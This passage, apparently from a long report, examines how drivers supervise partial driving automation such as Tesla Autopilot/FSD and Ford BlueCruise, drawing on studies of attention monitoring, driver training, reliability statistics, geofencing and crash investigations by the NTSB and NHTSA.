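A driver can also learn to satisfy the monitoring system without watching the road any better. *Finding windows of opportunity*, an IIHS study, followed people using Tesla's Autopilot for a month. According to Safe Home Alabama's *How drivers adapt to partial automation safeguards over time*, the study had 14 participants, who drove a 2020 Model 3 and had never used partial automation before the study.

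Drivers learned to answer the car's attention reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month. But they also spent more time looking away and doing other things, and the number of first reminders rose. Sixteen times, a driver ignored the reminders for so long that the car locked them out of Autopilot. The researchers see some hope in the faster responses, since people who can learn a safeguard's rules can also learn better habits from a stricter one.

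Counting only the serious alerts would have suggested that these drivers were becoming more attentive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, which combines a survey with observation of real driving, reports a related pattern. More experienced users said they felt more comfortable not monitoring the system closely, and the observed drivers received system warnings more often as they gained experience.

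### A barricade on the fifth drive

Most field trials of this kind use highways, but Nkusi's team studied city driving in a simulator in Munich. Their 45 participants each took five 25-minute drives on a commuting route, a day or two apart. The simulated car handled traffic lights and pedestrians well. It allowed hands-free driving but warned people who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty.

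For 22 of the participants, the system worked perfectly until near the end of the fifth drive. The car then approached a construction barricade in its lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before the barricade. The car did not slow down or change lanes, and the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had almost six seconds before hitting the barricade.

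On every drive, the other 23 had met five situations the system could not handle, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain. Each time, the car prompted them to take over, and its automation switched off four seconds later. These drivers trusted the system less and reacted significantly faster when it failed without warning, although the prompts could have made them too confident that the car would always warn them.

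| | No earlier limits (22 people) | Five limits on each drive (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the obstacle | 2 | 1 |

The collision counts are too small to compare. The two groups also took part several months apart, and most participants were young men who knew they were in an experiment. The researchers asked everyone to keep the system on as much as possible, so owners who can switch it off freely may behave differently.

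In the group without announced limits, trust was significantly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but the share of time people spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20%. The monitoring system may have kept that share from rising. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, though Nkusi and colleagues didn't test that change statistically.

The results suggest that a moderately limited system can sometimes keep a driver more alert than one that almost never prompts the driver for help. As city systems improve, drivers will run into fewer limits that remind them to supervise. Telling drivers clearly about real limits may have some of the same benefit, though making a car fail more often would be a poor remedy.

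### Why a reliable car is harder to supervise

A driver who looks away from the road while the system is driving will almost always come to no harm. At 20 mph, a system with one critical failure per 2,000 city miles fails once every 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, so the chance that a failure begins during a given two-second glance is one in 180,000. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, the chance falls to one in 1.8 million. Each harmless glance makes the next one seem more reasonable, even though a glance that coincides with a failure is just as dangerous as before.

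Boredom makes this worse. Nkusi and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 warning that long periods of passive monitoring make people less vigilant and less able to take over. The Department for Transport's review also found that drivers were less attentive and less aware of what was happening around them when using Level 2 systems than when driving by hand.

Drivers often leave the system on when they are least able to supervise it. In a survey of regular users, *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, people said they switched it off mainly because they didn't trust it or because driving was fun, and rarely because they were bored or sleepy. Those who trusted the system more did more unrelated things while it was on. The title of a study based on 103 interviews, *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*,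 suggests that some drivers know they trust the system too much.

A driver who is watching the road may see a barricade and still wait because she expects the car to brake. We can't tell from the Munich experiment how many of the late drivers did this, because it analyzed where people looked only until the failure began. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when cruise control failed, while their trust in it had no effect. A driver's belief about what the car will do at the barricade may therefore matter more than her general trust in the car.

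This is especially dangerous in town, where a driver has so little time to brake. If she spends that time waiting for the car to react, she will be too late to prevent the mistake.

### What Tesla's attention data add

Tesla gives a more favourable picture in its European filing. Of 513 million lane changes made with FSD on in North America, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver monitoring system. In 0.6% of cases, the car had asked the driver to look at the road. On highways, drivers had 67% fewer fatigue events with FSD on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla takes these results as evidence that its monitoring keeps drivers attentive.

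These drivers were ordinary customers, and there were far more of them than in any field trial, which is a strength. But 2.5% of 513 million lane changes is still nearly 13 million made shortly after a warning. Drivers who got no warning may still have been looking away, because a monitoring system allows some time looking away before it reacts. The seven seconds before a lane change also may not be typical of a long drive, since a driver who sees the indicator come on has a reason to look up.

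The fatigue result is harder to dismiss, because the survey of regular users suggests that tired drivers rarely switch FSD off and drive by hand, which would make manual driving look worse. However, Tesla didn't control for time of day, so manual driving may include more late-night trips. FSD's monitoring may also help by alerting people before they become drowsy. If so, the result wouldn't apply to a car with weaker monitoring.

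Tesla also reports that more than 90% of drivers in its European engineering cars made at least one relevant check, such as looking at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen, before the car crossed a lane line. Tesla concludes that FSD doesn't make people complacent during these manoeuvres. But these drivers were in a test programme, so the result is weak evidence about a commuter who has used FSD every day for a year.

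Tesla's figures are also averages across many drivers, while the field trials followed individuals as they gained experience. Average attention could be good even if each new owner becomes less careful over time. Tesla could show whether this happens by publishing warnings per hour on each type of road for owners in their first month, third month and first year with FSD. Until it does, owners have to keep track of their own attention.

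### A routine for learning without taking extra risks

By filling in a simple log after parking, drivers can avoid counting highway miles as evidence of how the car performs on city streets. The invented example below covers a month of commuting, with 30 highway miles and 10 city miles on each of 20 working days.

| | Highway | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 600 | 200 |
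| Takeovers to correct a dangerous mistake | 0 | 1 |
| Takeovers as a precaution | 0 | 6 |
| First attention alerts | 5 | 1 |
| Best guess, starting from one failure in 500 miles | One in 1,100 | One in 350 |

A driver who records where each takeover happened, what the car was trying to do, and the weather and light can find a bad junction even when she has far too few miles to estimate a rate for the whole city. Precautionary takeovers need their own row because nobody knows what the car would have done. If all six were at the same left turn, the month's driving provides no evidence that the car can make that turn.

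After each software update, she should start a new log and return to her original guess. In the Volvo trial, for example, the dealer's paperwork gave little detail about what the first update had changed. A researcher found on a test drive that the car now kept steering in places where it used to stop steering, such as in curves and past exits without lane lines. A driver who had learned from the old version when to expect a handover would have been wrong about the new one.

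After a software update, a driver should keep her notes on places where the car had trouble, but she should stop treating the trouble-free miles from before the update as evidence of how it drives now. An outdated warning only makes her pay a little extra attention at one junction, while relying on an outdated clean record could cause a crash.

Restarting the log after each software update also limits how much one driver can learn about rare failures. If an update arrives every month, this commuter never has more than 200 city miles with the same software. Even with no failures, her best guess at the failure rate can't be lower than one in 700 miles. She can use her log to learn where to be careful, but not to establish that the system is safe enough for her to stop watching.

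A driver can learn from ordinary driving by watching closely and taking over as soon as she has doubts. Letting the car approach a red light to see whether it stops is a dangerous way to get more evidence, because waiting uses up time she may need to brake, and the people crossing the road haven't agreed to take part. It would also take many tests. If the car fails at one light in 1,000, she would need about 700 tests for an even chance of seeing a failure.

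The alerts in the log help her check her own attention. In this example, she spent about ten hours on each type of road and got five alerts on the highway but one in the city, so she is probably watching the road less closely on the highway. She should count first alerts as well as serious ones, since the Autopilot users had fewer serious alerts while they were looking away more. If she gets more alerts from month to month, she can drive part of the highway by hand or put her phone out of reach. If the cause is sleepiness, she needs to stop and rest.

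## Teaching drivers where a system is weak

Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction in these systems and learn mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Formal lessons improve their understanding. The AAA Foundation's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* points out that researchers know much less about which features make a lesson effective. Even a driver who understands a system may not supervise it well. For example, she may know that her car has trouble with roundabouts but still be reading a message as it enters one.

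### A list of limits or a plain statement of responsibility

The obvious way to teach drivers the weaknesses of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) is to list them. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared such a list with a lesson about the driver's job. Each group watched a video of about eight minutes on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance. The list video covered 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 in which the lane keeping might not.

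The other video covered only two situations, a slower car cutting in and missing lane markings. It showed each one twice, once with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, and once with a driver who was watching the road and avoided the crash.

The researchers tested 61 people over video calls, about half of whom had used both features before. Everyone watched 16 dashcam clips before the lesson, straight after it, and at least four weeks later. A driver would have had to take over in eight of the clips. After each clip, participants described what they would do if they were using the two features.

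Someone can do better on the takeover clips simply by taking over more often, so the researchers used signal detection theory to separate skill from caution. Let *H* be the share of takeover clips in which a person would take over, and *F* the share of the other clips in which they would. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with *z*(50%) = 0. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

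A higher *d*′ means the person is better at telling the two kinds of clip apart. A negative *c* means they lean towards taking over regardless of what the clip contains. The people in this table are invented.

| | Takes over when necessary | Takes over when unnecessary | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a lesson | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After a lesson that only adds caution | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
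| After a lesson that adds skill | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Neither video raised *d*′ more than the other. Scores rose among people who had never used the features and didn't change among those who had. Both videos made people readier to take over. The video listing the limits had a stronger effect, though the difference between the groups was no longer significant at the follow-up. People who had seen that video also trusted the features less in clips where the features would have worked.

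The two groups were equally good at picking out real limits when asked what the features could do. The researchers asked these questions only after the lesson, so the answers don't show how much people learned from either video.

DeGuzman and Donmez regard the extra caution as a drawback of the list. In town, an unnecessary takeover usually does little harm, so the caution could be useful there if it carried over into people's driving, but a simulator study suggests that it doesn't. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), DeGuzman describes how 40 people drove with both features on, 13 after each kind of video and 14 after neither. The journal version is *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024).

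Participants could also do a search task on a tablet, and the researchers promised a bonus for doing well at both the task and the driving. An attention monitor showed a red eye after the driver looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. Each participant faced eight events, such as a tractor blocking a bend or a car pulling out to pass a truck. In four, the cruise control couldn't brake hard enough, so the driver had to act.

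Before any sign of trouble, the responsibility group made fewer glances of three seconds or more at the tablet than either of the other groups. DeGuzman also found that both the responsibility group and the untrained group took over sooner than the people who had seen the list, so eight minutes on limitations apparently left drivers slower to act than no lesson. Drivers who had seen the list may have spent time working out whether the scene was on it, but the study can't confirm this. The groups were also small, and even the untrained group had already met two sudden braking hazards in a practice drive.

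Drivers may still need examples. The responsibility video contained two, and the group that saw it improved more in events the video had covered, where they spent a larger share of the time looking at the early signs. A driver who has seen what can happen at an unprotected left turn may therefore watch more closely there than at a rail crossing that nobody mentioned.

This favours teaching a few common or dangerous situations over covering everything. Even four road classes, three kinds of weather and three kinds of light make 36 combinations, nearly as many as the 41 limits listed in one of the videos. All the events in the simulator took place on highways and rural roads, so the value of this approach in town is an inference.

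The best time to teach drivers where a system is weak is probably before their first drive. In a survey of drivers in the United States and Canada, DeGuzman measured how well people could tell what adaptive cruise control can do from what it can't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, owners scored 0.62 and people who had never used it scored 0.59, a difference that could be due to chance. But owners were more inclined to say that the system could do whatever the question described.

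The survey found that people who had never used this kind of cruise control trusted it less if they understood it better, but it found no such link among owners. Because it compared different people at one time, it can't show that using the system weakened the link, but it gives no reason to expect owners to correct their beliefs with experience.

### What the description does to supervision

Drivers usually hear a system's name and a salesperson's description before they hear about its limits. In an AAA Foundation experiment that Autonomous Vehicle International describes, 90 people learned about the same driving assistance system and then drove the same vehicle. Half heard it called "AutonoDrive" and got upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The others heard it called "DriveAssist" and got training that focused more on its limits and the driver's responsibility.

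The AutonoDrive group ended up more confident in the system, and some were overconfident. The name and the training changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the name alone contributed. A carmaker that keeps an ambitious name can't count on careful training to offset its effect.

Descriptions can also change what drivers do with their hands. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people in Virginia an Infiniti with steering software they could make better or worse. The better version kept the car centred and handled most curves, while the worse one let the car wander from side to side and couldn't take curves without help.

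The researchers varied the description separately, telling half the participants that they "will likely need to intervene" and the other half that they might need to "in rare circumstances". So some people heard an accurate description of their car, while others were led to expect too much or too little of it.

On a 36-mile public drive, drivers who expected few interventions had 3.1 times the odds of having their hands off the wheel compared with drivers who had been warned. If 20% of the warned drivers had their hands off, about 44% of the reassured drivers would too. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.0 to 9.3, so the 44% could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The evidence also comes from only three 15-second samples per driver.

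Steering quality had no detectable effect on how drivers used their hands on that drive. Although they could feel the car wandering, what they had heard beforehand predicted their behaviour better than how well the car steered. This is a concern when teaching drivers how the system differs by road type, because a fair description of it on highways, such as "you will rarely need to intervene", may also lead them to supervise it less closely in town. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers switched the automation off in areas with traffic lights.

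Later, on a test track, the car either drifted out of its lane or came up on a slow vehicle after the vehicle ahead swerved away. The descriptions had no significant effect on how quickly drivers dealt with these surprises. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted after six seconds, and the experimenter stepped in. Some of the drivers who faced the slow vehicle were watching the road but wanted to "see what the car would do". Drivers can't learn when to stop waiting from a description of the system's general reliability, so a lesson has to include that as well.

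Exaggerating a system's faults would be a poor solution. In Beggiato and Krems's cruise control experiment, drivers who had read about imaginary failures trusted and accepted the system less than drivers who had read a correct description, and they needed more mental effort to form a realistic picture of it. Russell and colleagues recommend describing capabilities and limits as accurately as possible. For a system that works on every kind of road, that means separate descriptions for highways and town streets.

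### Reading about failures and practising for them

Practice might help where reading doesn't, but simulator training has had mixed results. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers into three equal groups. None of the drivers had used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping before. One group read extracts from owner's manuals, another studied short texts and pictures on a tablet, and the third faced eight difficult situations in a simulator, including a motorcycle, a lane closed by cones, and fog.

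The table gives scores that follow from the researchers' statistical models, for a middle-aged woman in each group.

| Lesson | True/false questions: before, straight after, up to a week later | Multiple-choice questions: before, straight after, up to a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 64%, 92%, 89% | 17%, 66%, 63% |
| Tablet | 68%, 86%, 89% | 16%, 83%, 76% |
| Simulator | 64%, 75%, 81% | 24%, 64%, 66% |

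Participants learned a good deal from all three lessons and remembered most of it. The tablet group gained more than the manual group on the multiple-choice questions straight after the lesson, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The simulator group improved less than the manual group on the true/false questions. The last test came after a drive of about 37 minutes in a real car, which may also have taught the participants something.

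There is much less evidence about behaviour. During that drive, which was mainly on highways, the tablet group switched lane keeping on 1.40 times as often as the manual group and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer engagement, but a driver can switch a feature on more often either because she takes over sensibly and then returns to it or because she keeps turning it off by accident. The researchers counted how often and how long people used the features but didn't judge whether each use suited the situation. They also cite an earlier comparison of manuals and multimedia lessons that found virtually no change in behaviour.

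Realistic controls may matter more than a realistic picture. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) split 84 people into four groups of 21 to compare ways of preparing them for a simulated Level 3 car. One group got no preparation, another watched a video, and two practised in a virtual reality headset, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

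All the tours improved drivers' performance the first time they had to take over, but only practice with a wheel and pedals improved the quality of their takeovers. Both headset groups spent about the same time on the same content, so the controls probably made the difference. The other groups had caught up after three requests to take over.

The simulated car gave ten seconds' notice before each takeover. A supervised system in town may give none, so this kind of practice teaches drivers the movements of a takeover but not how to notice that the car is making a mistake. The participants were also young, with an average age of 24.

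A surprise can teach drivers to watch the road. After the staged failure on the Virginia track, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points, and by 8 points when they had a video to watch. Their odds of driving with their hands off the wheel fell by about half. They changed their behavior even though the researchers had told them that no further surprises were coming, and their stated trust in the steering didn't change significantly. Drivers' behavior is therefore a better test of whether a lesson worked than a questionnaire about trust.

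It would be hard to give every buyer such an experience. The Virginia car had a second driver in the back seat with hidden controls, and the headset practice took almost an hour. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 figure that dealerships take about 30 minutes in total to hand over a new car. A short video about responsibility and then a few practice takeovers on an empty road or in a car park would fit into that time.

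### Telling drivers how often a system fails

Few experiments have tested giving drivers reliability figures, and they mostly concern warnings. Russell and colleagues summarise a 2003 simulator study by Bliss and Acton, who told drivers in advance whether a collision alarm would be correct 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Drivers with the 50% alarm responded to it less often, but they checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving and had fewer collisions than drivers with the 100% alarm.

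So drivers who expect errors may check for themselves. But these drivers also experienced the errors, so the study can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the alarm's behaviour. They were also steering the car, and a person who is only supervising may respond differently.

Poor reliability can also make drivers slower to take over. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people drive a simulated Level 3 car with a voice assistant whose information was correct 100% or 67% of the time. Drivers with the accurate assistant took over faster. A car that makes driving mistakes gives people a reason to watch the road, but inaccurate warnings may lead them to ignore a correct warning.

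None of these experiments told drivers how many miles a system covers between failures on each type of road. The case for giving drivers these figures therefore rests on arithmetic, and the figures may not improve how well drivers supervise the system.

Failures per 1,000 miles are easier to compare than miles between failures. An improvement from 500 to 1,000 miles between failures prevents one failure in every 1,000 miles. An improvement from 1,000 to 10,000 prevents only 0.9, even though it looks much larger. A driver comparing two routes can also estimate the failures on each by multiplying the failure rate on each stretch by its length and adding the results.

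Data from many cars could also help keep a driver from reading too much into her own clean record. Suppose a company's drivers take over 24 times to correct dangerous mistakes in 20,000 town miles, or once every 833 miles. A new driver starts with that estimate and drives 1,000 town miles without trouble. Her updated estimate is 24 in 21,000, or one in 875, so she has almost no reason to relax. If she had started from a vague guess of one in 500, as in the earlier example, the same clean record would have changed her estimate to one in 1,500.

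She also needs to know what to expect each month. If she drives 200 town miles a month and the car makes dangerous mistakes at the company's rate, she has a 79% chance of seeing none in any one month. Telling her in a briefing that she will probably see nothing go wrong this month makes her less likely to take a quiet month as proof that the car is safe.

Good numbers can make drivers less careful, though. A driver with a five-mile trip who reads "one mistake in 833 miles" may think it's safe to look at her phone, much as the phrase "rare circumstances" seems to have encouraged the Virginia drivers to let go of the wheel. The figure should always come with an instruction to keep watching, since a mistake in town can leave the driver only a couple of seconds to brake.

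### Explaining what a system learned from

Explaining why a system fails could help drivers in situations that a lesson has no room to cover. Zhang's materials, for instance, explained that the camera may be unable to see lane markings in fog, and a driver can extend this to heavy rain or snow. The lessons described here covered cruise control and lane keeping, and explained failures in terms of sensors, brakes and steering. None explained which roads a system had learned from.

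A system trained on recorded driving needs a different explanation, which is that it may do worse in situations that were rare in those recordings. This explanation is harder to use because a driver doesn't know what the recordings contained. She might wrongly assume that a quiet residential street is risky because her car rarely drives on one, or that a busy left turn must be safe because she makes it every day.

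Telling drivers "This car learned mostly on highways" would be even worse, because it may be false for a current system. A teacher can safely say that the car learned from examples, that it may handle unusual situations worse than ordinary ones, and that a clean highway record is little evidence of how it will perform in a town. The teacher should then cover concrete situations, because the drivers in DeGuzman's study improved most in the events they had seen.

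To find out whether the explanation adds anything, researchers could give every participant the same three situations and explain the role of training examples to only half of them. They would then test everyone on new situations, including easy ones. If the explanation works, *d*′ should be higher in the group that heard it. If that group takes over more often but its *d*′ is no higher, the explanation has only made people more cautious.

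### Signals during the drive

Drivers can't learn from a page they read at home that the sun has just blinded a camera, so some designs display information during the drive, such as a gauge of how certain the system is. Taylor and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that people generally perform better with an automated system when it shows more of what it is doing. They list a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues among those with this result. They also report that information about uncertainty may lower trust, which could help a driver who trusts her car too much in town.

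Extra information takes up drivers' attention, and some studies found that it worsened performance when people had little time. In one study of a collision avoidance system, longer spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of a highly reliable system. Taylor and colleagues cite other work which found that, for safety, drivers need to know how the system has interpreted its surroundings and what it plans to do. A display of nearby vehicles and the car's planned path shows both.

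One experiment compared two assistants that spoke to the driver. The first named an event and gave the reason for it at the same time. The second named the event and gave the reason only if the driver asked. Drivers found the second assistant more natural and felt that it responded faster.

At 25 mph, a car covers 45 metres during a four-second spoken message. If gentle braking for a junction should begin 31 metres before the line, the message has to start at least 76 metres before the line to finish in time. Explanations of that length should come well before a junction, and a light or a single tone is better suited to an urgent warning.

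Late warnings can do harm. Russell and colleagues describe a 2006 simulator study by Abe and Richardson in which drivers following another car at a long distance braked later with a late alarm than with no alarm, which may be because they were waiting for it. In town, a driver who learns to wait for the uncertainty light could lose the two seconds she has to react.

Another problem is that when failures are rare, most warnings can be unnecessary. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake at one junction in 1,000, and a warning light comes on before 90% of those mistakes but also at 5% of all other junctions. Over 1,000 junctions, the light would come on about 51 times, and only about one of those warnings would precede a mistake. Most drivers would soon stop paying attention to the light.

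Drivers may be more patient with unnecessary warnings if they can see the reason for them. In a 2007 study by Lees and Lee, also in Russell's review, drivers responded more to unnecessary alarms that followed a real event on the road than to alarms with no visible cause. Only the alarms with no visible cause reduced their trust. So a map-based reminder before every rail crossing might remain useful even if the car usually handles crossings well.

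An uncertainty gauge also works only if the system can detect when it is performing poorly. NHTSA found that Tesla's software sometimes failed to do this in poor visibility. Drivers should treat a warning as a reason to take over, but stay alert even when there isn't one.

### A one-page briefing

The sample below is for the invented company. Its drivers logged 12 takeovers to correct dangerous mistakes in 60,000 miles on highways, 6 in 15,000 miles on arterial roads, and 24 in 20,000 miles on town streets. The ranges are 95% intervals from the Poisson formula.

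> You are driving even when the car is steering, so you need to watch the road and keep your hands on the wheel, on highways and in town. This page is for software version 8.2, and its figures come from our own cars from August to October 2026. If your screen shows another version, the figures are out of date. The maker designed this system for highways, main roads and town streets, and it stays on even where it makes more mistakes.

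| Type of road | Dangerous mistakes per 1,000 miles | Likely range | What you will probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | None in most months |
| Main road | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | None in most months |
| Town street | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 | None in most months, even though the rate is about six times the highway rate |

Drivers should take over early in three situations. Before a left turn across oncoming traffic, they should take over while the car is still waiting. Before a rail crossing, they should do so as soon as they see the signs. In low sun, fog or dust, they should take over without waiting for a warning. Anywhere else, drivers should brake if they are wondering whether the car will.

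The three situations come from investigations and from reasoning about driving networks, and a company should replace them with its own if its logs show that the system is weak in other situations. The ranges also don't account for mistakes the company's drivers may have missed or harmless ones they may have recorded. Some parts of the page are much better supported than others.

| Part of the briefing | Support from experiments |
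|---|---|
| Statement of responsibility | Fewer long glances away and earlier takeovers than with a list of limits, in DeGuzman's simulator study of 40 people. It used a video with crashes, not a printed page. |
| Plain description, without promises | Less overconfidence among 90 people, and more hands on the wheel among the 96 drivers that Russell and colleagues studied |
| Three situations | Partial: extra benefit in the events that the responsibility video covered |
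| Intended roads | Lessons on limits raised quiz scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but its measures of behaviour are hard to interpret |
| Mistakes by type of road, with ranges | None for road types. The nearest evidence concerns drivers who knew an alarm's overall reliability. |
| Software version and date | None. Updates can change how a system drives, so old figures may mislead. |
| "If you are wondering, brake" | None as a printed rule. It addresses the drivers in Virginia who waited to see what the car would do. |

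A manager could go through the page with each driver before the first trip, show a short video of a distracted driver crashing, and have the driver practise taking over with the brake and the wheel. A reminder on the car's screen might help drivers remember what they learned. Czupi and Shi (2025) studied text reminders of this kind in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*. They point out that researchers have paid far less attention to how drivers learn their new role than to the technical requirements for the cars.

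The company could also test whether its page works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its drivers before the rest. It would then compare first attention alerts per hour between the two groups, separately for highways and town streets. If drivers without the page get one alert every two hours on the highway, the company needs roughly 95 highway hours in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. If they get one every ten hours in town, it needs about 470 town hours in each group for the same chance. A real trial would have to run longer because some drivers get far more alerts than others.

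## Keeping a system off unsuitable roads when drivers misjudge it

When information doesn't change what drivers do, the maker can program the car to block the system on certain roads or for certain drivers, and a regulator can require the maker to do so.

### How restrictions work and where they fail

A map of permitted roads, or geofence, is the most predictable restriction. The car estimates its position by satellite, matches it to a stretch of road on a stored map, and checks whether the maker has approved that stretch. Because the map also shows where approval ends, the car can warn the driver in advance. At 60 mph, a ten-second warning has to start about 270 metres before that point. The check can fail if the position estimate is slightly off, for example where a service road runs ten metres from a highway, or if the road has changed since it was mapped.

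Carmakers can also block the system on whole classes of road or in bad weather. Blocking it on every urban collector road requires only a map label, but that label covers quiet streets as well as awkward junctions. Blocking it in fog or glare requires software that detects when the cameras are impaired, and NHTSA found that Tesla's software sometimes failed to do this. It is also safer to keep the system from turning on at the start of a drive than to switch it off in fog at 70 mph, when the driver may not be ready to take over.

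Attention checks monitor the driver rather than limit which roads the system can be used on. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car gives a warning when she has looked away for too long, which was five seconds on the Fords described below. A driver in town may have only two seconds to brake, so a warning that comes soon enough on a highway can come too late there. A two-second limit could wrongly warn careful drivers, who look sideways a lot at junctions. To avoid this, the system would have to allow looks at mirrors and side windows, but it can't easily distinguish a check for cyclists from a glance at a shop.

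Some makers could keep the system locked until the driver has watched a lesson or passed a test. This would reach people who never open a manual, but an owner could pass the test and then lend the car to someone who hasn't. Most tests also measure knowledge, which may not make drivers take over sooner. In DeGuzman's simulator, drivers who had studied a list of limits took over later than those who had no lesson. Tesla has tried testing behaviour instead. From 2021 until late 2022, it gave its FSD test software to American owners whose manual driving earned a high enough "Safety Score". That score covered skills such as smooth braking, but it didn't measure how well owners would watch a car that rarely makes mistakes.

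Suspending the system is for drivers who keep ignoring warnings. Mueller and colleagues recommend reminders that escalate through more than one sense, followed by countermeasures if the driver still doesn't respond. The car can suspend the system only after detecting misuse, and doing so mid-drive gives full control to someone who may be falling asleep.

### What the NTSB asked for in 2017

The NTSB began asking for such limits after a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In 2017 the board asked the six carmakers then selling Level 2 systems to prevent drivers from using them in conditions the systems weren't designed for. It also asked the carmakers to find a better way to check that drivers were engaged than measuring force on the steering wheel.

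At the February 2020 hearing on the Mountain View crash, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that five of the six carmakers had replied and that Tesla, which held that design domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, had not. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) still rates five carmakers' responses to the request for better driver monitoring as acceptable and one as unacceptable. The board can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can order a recall.

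### The 2023 Autopilot recall

In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing its steering feature. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to update the software. The update did not confine the feature to highways, but it made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used the feature away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. It also temporarily suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

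In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. It then opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the problem, and soon listed 20 crashes in cars that had received it. That count alone doesn't show that the update failed, because the number of crashes also depends on how far the updated cars had driven.

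NHTSA was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This weakness is more obvious, since the owners who choose a stricter setting are probably not the ones who most need it. Anyone citing the recall as evidence for or against attention checks should check the current status of NHTSA's inquiry, RQ24009.

### Two crashes on approved highways

Ford's hands-free BlueCruise has a geofence, which Autopilot lacked. The NTSB calls geofencing a beneficial safety measure because it doesn't depend on drivers obeying a manual. But two fatal crashes happened on roads where Ford permitted hands-free driving.

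On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments earlier. Eight days later, shortly after 3 am, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph, killing their drivers. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked in either crash.

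A road map doesn't show whether a vehicle has stopped in the lane ahead. Ford had also designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it wouldn't slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit, so even a driver who had read it carefully wouldn't have known. The separate emergency braking system didn't activate in either crash.

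In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the car's central screen. Each look at the road reset the attention check's five-second timer, so the car treated him as attentive. The European safety rating programme Euro NCAP uses a stricter rule for its top ratings. It adds up glances away from the road until they total ten seconds within any thirty-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the total, so none of the driver's three looks would have done so.

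The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. A picture taken two seconds before the crash showed her facing forward and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical car. Whenever he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, the monitoring camera recorded him as looking through the windshield.

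She was also driving through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, but the car's map still listed 55 mph. Ford's cameras can read temporary signs and override the map, but the optional speed limiter appears to have been off. Even with it on, she could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph.

Ford's geofence also applies only to hands-free driving. If the driver keeps her hands on the wheel, the same car will steer itself on most roads with adequate lane markings, at up to 113 mph. A driver who leaves the approved highway can therefore still use steering assistance in town, though this hands-on mode played no part in these crashes.

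The NTSB asked Ford to detect short glances away from the road that add up, detect phones held in the driver's line of sight, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and set tighter speed tolerances. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, and NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson.

### The Dutch approval of FSD

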